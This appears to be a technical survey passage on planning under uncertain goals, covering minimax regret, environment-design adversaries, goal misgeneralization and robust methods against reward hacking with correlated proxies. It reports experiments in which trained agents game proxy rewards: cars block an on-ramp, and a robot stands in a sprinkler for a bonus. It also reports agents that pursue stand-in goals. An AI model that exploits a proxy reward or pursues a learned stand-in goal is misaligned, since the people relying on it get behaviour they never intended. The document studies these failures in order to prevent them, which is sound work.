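Gilbert and Spanjaard cite a proof by Kasperski and Zielinski that an agent planning for the midpoint of every reward range has a largest regret at most twice the smallest achievable. They apply it to problems such as finding the shortest path, but the argument also works for visit frequencies when each reward has its own bounds. The agent's largest regret can reach this limit. For example, if two options are each worth anything from 0 to 1, the agent may take one and risk a regret of 1, while choosing by coin toss risks only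 0.5.

The midpoint policy's regret is at most twice the smallest achievable regret, so once the questions have reduced the smallest achievable regret to zero, the midpoint policy is optimal too. Imagining an opponent may therefore have been more useful for choosing questions than for choosing policies. It identifies the rewards that affect the agent's choice, and the agent can ask about them without believing they take their worst values.

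### Doing at least as well as a teacher

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), consider an apprentice that watches an expert but doesn't know the expert's reward function. It knows a list of features that matter, such as speed and safety, and that more of each is better. It doesn't know their weights $w$, which are never negative and add up to one. Let $\mu(\psi)$ be the total of each feature that the apprentice's policy $\psi$ produces, counting later steps for less, and $\mu_E$ the expert's totals. The apprentice solves

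$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\ \big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big]$$

The value $v^*$ can't be negative. By the minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent announces the weights first, and the best policy for known weights is at least as good as the expert's. The value is positive whenever some policy beats the expert on every feature.

Suppose one policy beats the expert by 4 on speed but trails by 1 on safety, and another beats the expert by 1 on both. A Bayesian who expects equal weights chooses the first because its average gain is 1.5. The apprentice chooses the second because it gains 1 whatever the weights are.

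To solve the game, the apprentice starts with equal weights on all the features and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert, and repeats. At the end it picks at random one of the policies it found and follows it throughout. The number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast, didn't care about collisions and had 1.1 of them per second. The apprentice drove just as fast but had 0.5 per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The apprentice drove at medium speed, hit no cars and stayed on the road. An earlier method, which tries to match the expert's feature totals, reproduced both experts'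 collisions.

The adversary is useful here because the expert's performance gives every goal the same zero point for measuring gains, which maximin usually lacks. In the worst case, the apprentice does no worse than if it copied the expert, whom its designer chose as a model. Because it has to do at least as well as the expert under every possible set of weights, it can't fall below the expert on any feature, however the designer scales the features.

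The apprentice also has to turn down trade-offs the user would accept. If the expert is so skilled that any gain in safety would reduce speed, the apprentice can't guarantee a better result than the expert's, even if the user would gladly slow down. If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature makes $v^*$ zero, because any change in a feature then counts as a loss under either the feature or its negative, and the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert.

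The guarantee covers only rewards that the features can express. Planning errors, errors in estimating the expert's totals, and missing features lower it by a known amount. If the features misstate the true reward by 0.01 per step and the discount is 0.95, the guarantee falls by up to 0.4, out of a largest possible total reward of about 20. A missing feature that matters a great deal could eliminate the guarantee.

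### Restless bandits

*Restless and Uncertain* (Killian, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applies double oracle to a more practical planning problem. A health programme sends automated messages to mothers and can have staff contact only some of them each week. Each mother's engagement changes over time whether or not anyone contacts her, which is why the model is called a restless bandit. The programme has only rough estimates of how contact affects engagement. Killian and colleagues looked for the policy that minimised the largest regret across a range of possible effects, using neural networks to find both sides' replies.

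Its largest regret was about half that of the best alternatives, which included planning for the bottom, middle or top of every range and choosing at random. The results were similar in an artificial problem, and the method also did best in a model of an epidemic.

The artificial problem helps explain the gain. It has three groups of patients, and treatment keeps a patient well with a probability between 0 and 1 in the first group, 0.05 and 0.9 in the second, and 0.1 and 0.95 in the third. The midpoints are 0.5, 0.475 and 0.525. A planner that uses the midpoints always treats the third group first, though that group's midpoint is only slightly higher and either of the others might respond far better. Spreading treatment across the groups lowers the average result only slightly here and greatly reduces the largest regret.

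This is weaker evidence about uncertain goals, because the programme's goal is known and only the facts are uncertain. Killian and colleagues also scored every policy by its largest regret, which only their method tried to minimize, and they found the bad cases with the same kind of search their method used in planning. Their proof that the method reaches the right answer assumes that both sides' replies are exact and that each side has finitely many choices.

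### Finding a worst case and believing in it

In the robot's game, the solution has the opponent choose one sensor placement with probability 42%. If a real opponent can work out the same solution, 42% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the sensor will be there. In the regret game, the solution gives Goals 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. These probabilities have the same mathematical role, but they come from the table's payoffs, not from evidence about the agent's goal.

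McMahan and colleagues also describe a case where the worst goal deserves full weight even without a hostile opponent. Three judges assess a welding robot, one for speed, one for power use and one for precision, and each can eliminate it, so its result depends on its lowest score. An agent that serves several people may be in the same position if any of them can veto its plan, but most goal uncertainty isn't like that.

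A recent comparison shows how much averaging loses even when the worst case is the test. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs* set out an exact search for the single policy with the smallest largest regret and compared it with other methods on 13 problems. One of these methods averages all the candidate models and plans for the result. These are five of the problems:

| Problem | What is uncertain | Largest regret from averaging | Lowest found by the exact search |
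|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance, 6 states | Costs | 580 | 555 |
| Maintenance, 51 states | Costs | 220 | 203 |
| Maintenance, 501 states | Costs | 63.3 | 59.9 |
| Disaster rescue, 100 states | The area's layout | 3.33 | 1.06 |
| Taxi | Passengers' reliability | 35.4 | 12.5 |

Only the maintenance problems resemble uncertainty about goals, because their candidates differ only in the costs of repairs and replacements. Averaging came within 9% of the best result in those problems but did much worse in the disaster and taxi problems. Averaging rewards gives exactly the Bayesian policy, but averaging several maps produces a map with half-blocked roads that matches none of them. Three versions of one maintenance problem can't show that averaging always does this well for uncertain rewards.

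*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* also considers an agent that learns which model is true just before it acts, but can prepare only a few policies in advance. Adding a second policy reduced the largest regret more than any later addition, and in some problems reduced it to zero. In the four-option table, an agent that prepares both A and B and then learns its goal has a largest regret of 0.1, compared with 2 if it prepares only C. The designer uses the regret game to choose which policies to prepare, but the agent still acts on its true goal.

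## Training experiments with adversarial situations

When a problem is too large to solve exactly, researchers can train a neural network while a second program, the opponent, chooses the situations the network trains in. In the experiments in this section, the researchers know the true reward and the opponent can't change it. The results are still relevant to uncertain goals, because an agent can learn the wrong goal from the right reward.

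### The wrong goal from the right reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which it avoids enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

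In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a stand-in goal that happened to earn high reward in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives the model an imperfect version of the intended goal. Most of the errors in earlier sections were misspecifications.

The trainer can't easily tell which stand-in goal an agent has learned. In another test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that 108 maze agents usually followed shape more than colour. Many of these agents trained on one goal and then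 on another, and the preferences they learned in the first stage persisted after the second. Brown and Young can predict such preferences fairly well from an agent's training history, but so far only in simple mazes.

One remedy is to train the agent in some situations where the intended goal and the stand-in goal call for different actions. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. But a trainer who hasn't noticed the stand-in goal won't know which situations to add. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent may learn the wrong goal if its training situations are ambiguous between two goals.

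### An opponent that designs levels

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed using an adversary to find useful training situations. The trainer leaves some features of the environment open, such as where the walls of a maze go, and a program fills them in to create a level.

The experiments compared three ways to choose training levels, each corresponding to a rule in Milnor's comparison. Choosing levels at random corresponds to giving every possibility the same probability. Choosing those where the agent earns least corresponds to maximin, and choosing those where its regret is largest corresponds to minimax regret.

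A maximin adversary can wall off the goal of the maze. The agent then gets no reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. A regret adversary gains nothing by building such a maze, because an agent that couldn't have done better has zero regret.

Dennis and colleagues prove that every minimax regret policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, if two conditions hold. First, every result is either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either group. Second, at least one policy succeeds in all of those levels.

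To see why, call the gap $C$. The policy that succeeds wherever possible always has regret below $C$, because it can lose only the spread among successes in a solvable level and the spread among failures in an unsolvable one. A policy that fails in a solvable level has regret of at least $C$ there, so it can't minimize the maximum regret.

Maximin has no such guarantee, as one of their examples shows:

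| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Success is impossible in Level 2, but maximin still chooses A, giving up 100 in Level 1 to avoid losing 1 in Level 2.

Another of the paper's examples is meant to show that averaging can also fail. One policy earns 75 in each of five levels, which counts as a success. Five other policies each earn 100 in four levels and fail with 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different level. If all the levels are equally likely, a Bayesian prefers any of these risky policies, which average 80. This is a weak objection to averaging, because an average of 80 is better than a certain 75 if the rewards measure what the agent should want. The theorem also assumes that the agent commits to a single policy. If the agent can choose one of the five risky policies at random,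 it expects 80 in every level. Its largest regret is then 20, against 25 for the safe policy, so minimax regret would also accept a one-in-five chance of failure.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that almost any ranking of policies is equivalent to averaging over levels with probabilities that depend on the policy. The ranking only has to place one policy below another when the first's best result is worse than the second's worst, and rank policies equally when they are certain to get the same result. So being able to describe a rule using an opponent who responds to the policy is hardly evidence for the rule.

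In practice, the best attainable reward in a level is rarely known, so the adversary can't calculate regret exactly. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent in the same levels and estimate regret as that agent's best score minus the first agent's average score. The adversary and the second agent both get more reward when this difference is larger. If faster solutions get more reward, the difference is largest in the easiest maze that only the second agent can solve, so the levels get harder as the first agent improves.

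The trained agents were tested on two difficult mazes designed by a person, with 50 attempts at each. Agents trained against the regret adversary succeeded in 40% of attempts at one maze and 18% at the other. Agents trained against a maximin adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels never solved either maze.

In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the maximin adversary could push at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The regret adversary kept the task possible, and the robot trained against it performed better when the robot's mass and the friction changed.

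### Cheese, dishes and keys

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked whether a regret adversary also prevents goal misgeneralization. They call a level distinguishing, or revealing, if some policy that is best for the stand-in goal falls more than a fixed amount $C$ short of the maximum reward under the true goal. In an ordinary level, every policy that is best for the stand-in goal is also best for the true goal.

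The paper's first theorem concerns training on a fixed mix of levels. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the share of revealing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, an agent that perfectly pursues the stand-in goal can meet this standard. It loses nothing in the ordinary levels, and the revealing levels are too rare to lower its average by more than $\varepsilon$. If a share $\beta$ of levels after training are revealing, its average loss can exceed $\beta C$. For example, if $C=0.5$ and revealing levels make up 1% of training but all levels afterwards, its average loss can rise from at most 0.01 to more than 0.5.

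Under the paper's second theorem, a policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average on any mix of the levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can act optimally in every level, and the smallest possible largest regret is therefore zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of zero can't fall more than $\varepsilon$ short in any level, however common the revealing ones become. If the adversary can only find levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the largest, the guarantee weakens by $\eta$.

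These theorems are only a limited argument against averaging. A policy with exactly the highest average reward would pursue the true goal in every level that had any chance of appearing in training. Averaging goes wrong here only because training stops early and rare levels hardly affect the average. Coming within 0.01 of the best reward in every level is also much harder than coming within 0.01 on average, so the theorems don't show which method gets better results for the same effort.

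The experiments address that question. A simulated mouse moves through mazes on a 13-by-13 grid in three tasks:

| Task | True goal | Stand-in goal | Revealing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

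In ordinary levels of the cheese tasks, the cheese is in the corner or on the dish. In revealing levels, it can be anywhere. The mouse's input describes the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which makes the mouse more likely to pursue the dish. In the keys task, opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is useful. Revealing levels have ten keys and three chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

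Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods:

- Ordinary training draws fresh levels at random from the mix.
- Prioritized level replay also draws from the mix, but it stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on those.
- ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. It can therefore turn one rare revealing level into many similar ones. In the main tests, its edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

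Both regret-based methods use the maximum reward the agent could have earned in a level. One estimates it as the highest reward the agent has earned in that level so far. The other calculates it exactly by finding the best route, which is possible only because the mazes are simple.

When ordinary training included too few revealing levels, agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the stand-in goal in revealing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal without losing their skills. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method learned the true goal when 1% of levels were revealing, and some needed fewer. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Even successful agents sometimes did badly when the cheese was in a few particular positions.

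When the mix contained no revealing levels, the standard methods had none to store or copy. A version of ACCEL whose edits could create revealing levels still succeeded.

A regret-based run in the cheese tasks took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for ordinary training, because the adversary needs extra trials to score levels. The extra computing time doesn't explain the difference in results, at least in the dish task. With one revealing level in 1,000, longer ordinary training gradually fixed the problem, as the first theorem would suggest. But when revealing levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did worse than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

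Ordinary training averages over levels, which makes it a Bayesian method with a bad prior here, because the agents trained mostly on ordinary levels and were then tested almost entirely on revealing ones. When a tenth of the training levels were revealing, averaging worked in all three tasks. The regret adversary's advantage is that it did not need labels for the revealing levels.

### The maximin adversary

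Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents against a maximin adversary in the cheese-in-the-corner and keys tasks. They used the same level-storing methods but kept the levels where the agent earned the least reward. These agents did badly even in ordinary levels, so the problem was that they failed to learn anything useful, more than that they learned the wrong goal.

In the cheese task, for most training mixes, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The unsolvable share fell to around half when revealing levels were most common, since walls block off a corner more easily than the middle of the maze. The researchers suspect that the agents mostly failed because they almost never earned a reward to learn from.

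Better training wouldn't solve the problem, according to a theorem in the same paper. A maximin agent has no reason to earn more in any level than it could earn in the worst one. If one level is unsolvable and rewards can't be negative, every policy's lowest reward is zero, so maximin ranks a mouse that finds the cheese in every solvable level no higher than one that never moves.

This result depends on the unsolvable levels being in the set. Without them, a mouse that ignored the cheese would have earned nothing in revealing levels, so a maximin adversary would have had good reason to choose those levels. Maximin might then have done fairly well. But someone would have had to identify and remove the unsolvable levels first, while a regret adversary with good estimates avoids them automatically.

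### When regret misleads

ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys task when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own best scores. Revealing levels have few chests, so an agent rarely earns a high reward in one by chance. If the agent has never done well in a level, the estimate leaves out the higher reward it could have earned there. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse by giving the adversary more ways to follow the biased estimates.

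Better estimators of the shortfall may help. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) identifies flaws in two standard estimators and proposes one that averages the estimated shortfall over a whole run instead of measuring it only from the start. The paper reports better results with this estimator, including for methods that store and replay levels.

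Training an agent on the situations where its regret is highest can fail when the agent can't see everything it needs to know, even if regret is measured exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze where the agent earns 1 at one end of the crossbar and loses 1 at the other, but can't see which end is which. The best it can do is guess, which leaves a regret of 1. In an ordinary maze, where reaching the goal earns 0.9, its regret is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes after the agent has nothing left to learn from them, and the agent gets almost no practice in ordinary mazes.

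In another test, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. In some levels it could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess, for ten times the stakes. When the agent has to guess, choosing at random leaves a regret of about 19.7. When the answer is visible, even the worst policy has a regret of only 2. The adversary almost always chose levels where the agent had to guess, so the agent never learned to use the answer when it could see it. In a simulated walking task with a similar trap, one robot scored −50 after regret training and −49 after maximin training.

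Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy called ReMiDi. After a round of regret training, ReMiDi holds the agent's behaviour fixed in situations that look the same as those it has already trained on. It then removes those levels and trains the agent against a regret adversary on the rest. The agent keeps its worst-case guarantee and can still improve elsewhere. With ReMiDi, the agent always pulled the correct lever when it could see the answer, and the robot scored 257.

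The researchers designed these tasks to cause stalling. They say stalling hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are imperfect. More accurate estimates could therefore help in tasks like keys and chests but make stalling more common elsewhere.

Regret can also be the same for a disappointing result and a disaster. Suppose an agent earns 50 in one level, where it could have earned 100, and −50 in another, where it could have earned 0. Its regret is 50 in both. But if doing nothing would have earned 0 in each, the agent did some good in the first level and harm in the second.

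Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this criticism of measuring results against the best attainable reward. They propose measuring harm against what would have happened without the agent. They reject the worst possible result as a reference point because the usual worry is an agent that does damage while pursuing another goal, not one that tries to do harm. The cheese and keys tasks can't test any of this, because a mouse's reward can never fall below zero.

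### From unknown situations to unknown rewards

The case against maximin largely carries over to uncertain goals. Goal 3, which alone decided the maximin choice in the four-option table, is like a nearly unsolvable maze. But all mazes share one reward function, so an unsolvable maze clearly offers nothing to gain, while comparing the stakes under different goals requires a common scale.

The success of regret training carries over less well to an agent that is uncertain about its goal. The second theorem guarantees near-perfect results because the mouse can see where the cheese is. The uncertain agent is more like the one in the T-maze, because it can't observe which goal is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for agents that can't see everything. It allows a further loss equal to the lowest worst-case regret any policy could achieve, minus the lowest average regret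 any policy could achieve on the mix of situations the agent actually faces.

The four-option table shows how large this loss can be if we treat the goal as a hidden feature of the level. Choosing C limits the agent's regret to 2, the lowest limit possible. If Goal 1 is true 90% of the time and Goal 2 the other 10%, A has an average regret of only 0.5, so the guarantee allows an extra loss of up to 1.5. The agent loses exactly that much by choosing C, which earns 3, instead of A, which averages 4.5.

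The experiments also assume that the trainer's reward is correct in the revealing levels. If it isn't, a regret adversary can make matters worse. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the mouse 5 points for knocking over a lamp, and one level in 1,000 contains a lamp. Ordinary training might never teach the mouse to knock lamps over. A regret adversary would select levels with lamps, because the mouse scores 5 points below the maximum there, and would keep training the mouse on them until it knocked over every lamp. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain there.

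## Training experiments with adversarial rewards

Several research groups have let the opponent choose the reward itself. The agent trains on a proxy reward, and the opponent may replace it with any reward that is close enough to the proxy by some measure. The researchers hold out a true reward to check whether preparing for the worst reward helps with the true one.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

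In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often optimizing a proxy reward eventually does harm. They generated small artificial problems, such as grids, cliffs and branching trees, and drew two random reward functions for each. One was the true reward, and the proxies were blends of the two. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the agent optimized the proxy harder.

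Their explanation is geometric. A policy's visit frequencies can be represented as a point inside a many-sided solid, and training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. At first the point moves along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

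This suggests a stopping rule for a designer who believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times its fastest possible rate. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, training stops when the gain falls below half the fastest rate. Up to that point, no reward within $\theta$ of the proxy can have fallen.

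The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but the agent lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. It lost this reward because it stops as soon as a single reward in the set would fall, even though most of the others would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the true angle is larger than the designer thought, the agent can do as badly as one that never stops early.

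They also derived a training objective that finds the policy with the best worst-case performance overall, rather than the best point along one training run. It splits the policy's visit frequencies into a part along the proxy's direction and a part perpendicular to it. The agent maximizes $\cos\theta$ times the first part minus $\sin\theta$ times the length of the second. Their main experiments tested only the stopping rule, but later work trained agents on a very similar objective.

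### Proxies that suit ordinary behaviour

The angle between two rewards gives all states equal weight, including ones that nobody visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers pick a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. For example, a designer of self-driving cars might reward average speed, since higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. In a simulation, cars trained on this proxy blocked a highway on-ramp. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars on the ramp didn't move.

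Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, such as typical human driving. The proxy can be wrong by any amount elsewhere. They say reward hacking has occurred when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Their method, called ORPO, subtracts a penalty that grows as the agent's visit frequencies move away from those of the reference policy. They tested this and related penalties on five tasks. Besides the traffic task, an agent sets lockdown levels in a pandemic with a proxy that leaves out political cost, or gives insulin to a simulated patient with a proxy based on the cost of treatment. In a toy problem, a robot waters tomatoes but also gets a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. In the last task, a language model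 answers prompts, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. These are the median true returns over five runs:

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
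| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | |

Optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in every task, and optimizing it with the best penalty did better. The penalized results are somewhat better than a designer should expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true return, which a designer normally can't see.

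The measure of distance also mattered. Designers of language models usually penalize differences in the actions the agent takes in each situation. In the glucose task, that penalty left the agent slightly worse than the reference policy. Giving a little less insulin at each step is a small change in actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

### Deriving the worst correlated reward

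Earlier theorems showed that a penalty of this kind can replace an explicit opponent. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead model the opponent directly in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and the agent maximizes its lowest return across that set.

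Let $\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ and $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the visit frequencies of the reference policy and the agent's policy, scaled to add up to one. Shift and scale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call the result $\tilde R$. The set then contains every $R$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R^2]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R\,\tilde R]=r$$

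Fixing the mean and variance of $R$ doesn't change which policy is best, but it gives maximin the zero point it usually lacks, because the reference policy now scores zero under every reward in the set.

Liu and colleagues solve for the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers and then confirm the answer with a geometric argument, which is shorter:

1. Let $L=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$, the factor by which the agent visits each state and action more often than the reference policy does. The agent's return is then an average under the reference policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L\,R]$.
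2. Every reward in the set has the form $R=r\tilde R+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$, where $U$ has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. The opponent chooses only $U$.
3. Split $L$ in the same way, as $L=1+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]\,\tilde R+W$. Here $W$ is the part of the agent's change in behaviour that the proxy doesn't account for.
4. The total size of the change is $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(L-1)^2]$, the chi-squared divergence. Removing the part along the proxy leaves $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[W^2]=\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2$.
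5. The opponent's choice affects the return only through $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[W\,U]$. This is lowest when $U$ points exactly opposite to $W$, where it equals $-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[W^2]}$.

The agent therefore maximizes

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2}$$

This has the same form as the objective Karwowski and colleagues derived, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle. Unlike in their objective, distances here depend on how often the reference policy visits each state.

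For example, suppose the reference policy chooses equally among four actions whose proxy scores are evenly spaced, at 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

| Policy | Average proxy score | $\chi^2$ | Worst case, $r=0.9$ | Worst case, $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top action | 1.34 | 3 | 0.73 | −0.28 |
| The top two equally | 0.89 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 50%, 33%, 17% and 0% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

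Of the three policies, always taking the top action has the best worst case if the correlation is 0.9, but it could be worse than the reference policy if the correlation is 0.5. The last policy raises each action's probability in proportion to its proxy score, so $W$ is zero and there is no penalty.

A policy is sure to beat the reference policy when $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]$ is greater than $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The bound behind ORPO guarantees an improvement under the same condition, and the stopping rule uses the same threshold, since $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is the sine of the angle. The newer objective gives an exact worst case, so it ranks policies differently, but it certifies the same policies as the older bound.

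### Averaging over the same set

If a Bayesian agent thinks each error $U$ in the uncertainty set is exactly as likely as its opposite, $-U$, the errors cancel, as Armstrong pointed out, and the agent maximizes the proxy. The traffic agent scored 55,000 points lower than the reference policy when it maximized the proxy.

Averaging with a natural-looking prior fails seriously here. Under that prior, blocking an on-ramp is equally likely to be better or worse than its proxy score suggests. A better prior would mark down strange actions with very high scores, with no need for an opponent. Liu and colleagues suggest training on the average of many sampled rewards as a possible alternative to their method, but if the sampled errors are symmetric, the agent would end up optimizing the proxy again.

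### Where the reference policy never goes

All three conditions on $R$ are averages under the reference policy. If the reference policy never takes some action in some state, the reward for that action there doesn't affect any of the conditions, so the opponent can make it arbitrarily low. In theory, a maximin agent will therefore never do anything the reference policy never does, however good it looks.

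In practice, the agent has to estimate $L$ from samples. In most of the tasks, Liu and colleagues do this with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. They found that ORPO's discriminator had too little training to do this well, so ORPO agents still went to unvisited places. In the traffic task, the agents spent about 0.04% of their time there. A variant they call ORPO\*, which trains the discriminator for longer, cut this to about 0.02%, and their own method, Max-Min, cut it to zero.

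If rewards could be infinitely bad in places the reference policy never visits, every agent that went there would get the same worst-case score. The worst-case scores therefore exclude those places, and the time each agent spends there is reported separately. This exclusion can affect the ranking. In the tomato task, ORPO\* has a better worst-case score than Max-Min but spends three times as long in the excluded places. Max-Min would rank higher only if rewards there could be lower than about −13,500, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy.

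### True return and worst-case return

Liu and colleagues compared Max-Min with ORPO and ORPO\* on the same five tasks, training all the agents on the proxy alone. They tried nine values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in each task and generally kept the value with the best worst-case return. For ORPO, they tuned on true return, as in the original work. This gives ORPO an advantage on true return and Max-Min an advantage on worst-case return.

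These are the true returns:

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO\* | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | | 16.32 |

Max-Min beat the reference policy in every task. ORPO did better than Max-Min in three of the tasks but worse than the reference policy in the pandemic task.

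The worst-case returns look very different. Each number is in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy, which scores zero:

| Task | $r$ | ORPO | ORPO\* | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | | −0.10 |

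Max-Min was trained to maximize the quantity that the second table measures, so its lead there shows that the training worked, but not that the worst case was worth preparing for.

The largest numbers are also hard to believe. Because the reward has a variance of 1 under the reference policy, it can be as low as −5 million only for something the reference policy does at most once in tens of trillions of steps. Liu and colleagues scored the pandemic policies on 20 sampled runs each, too few to observe anything that rare, so the figure depends on the discriminator's estimate of how rare the event is.

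By this standard, the reference policy also beats every trained agent, because it scores zero and they all score below zero. The Max-Min agents were useful partly because they did not fully achieve their objective. A perfect maximin agent could have kept the reference policy and given up all the improvement in the first table, including the fall in the glucose agent's losses from 79,700 to 48,200.

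A fairer test is to evaluate the agents on many possible true rewards instead of only the worst one. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 weightings of the features in the true reward at each level of correlation. Max-Min had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. This is better evidence for the method, because the agent hadn't trained on that average. But none of the other agents had either, so the result still doesn't show that an opponent is needed.

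### Rewards built from known features

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their set may contain absurd rewards and make the agent too cautious. To address this, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The opponent can choose only the weights, which can't be negative, so it can no longer attach a huge penalty to one rare situation unless some feature already measures what is wrong with that situation.

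This improved the true return in both tasks where it was tried, from −750 to −675 in traffic and from −11.01 to −9.90 in the pandemic task. The pandemic result was the best of any method tested on that task. The traffic result nearly matched ORPO's, and the agent was tuned without using the true return.

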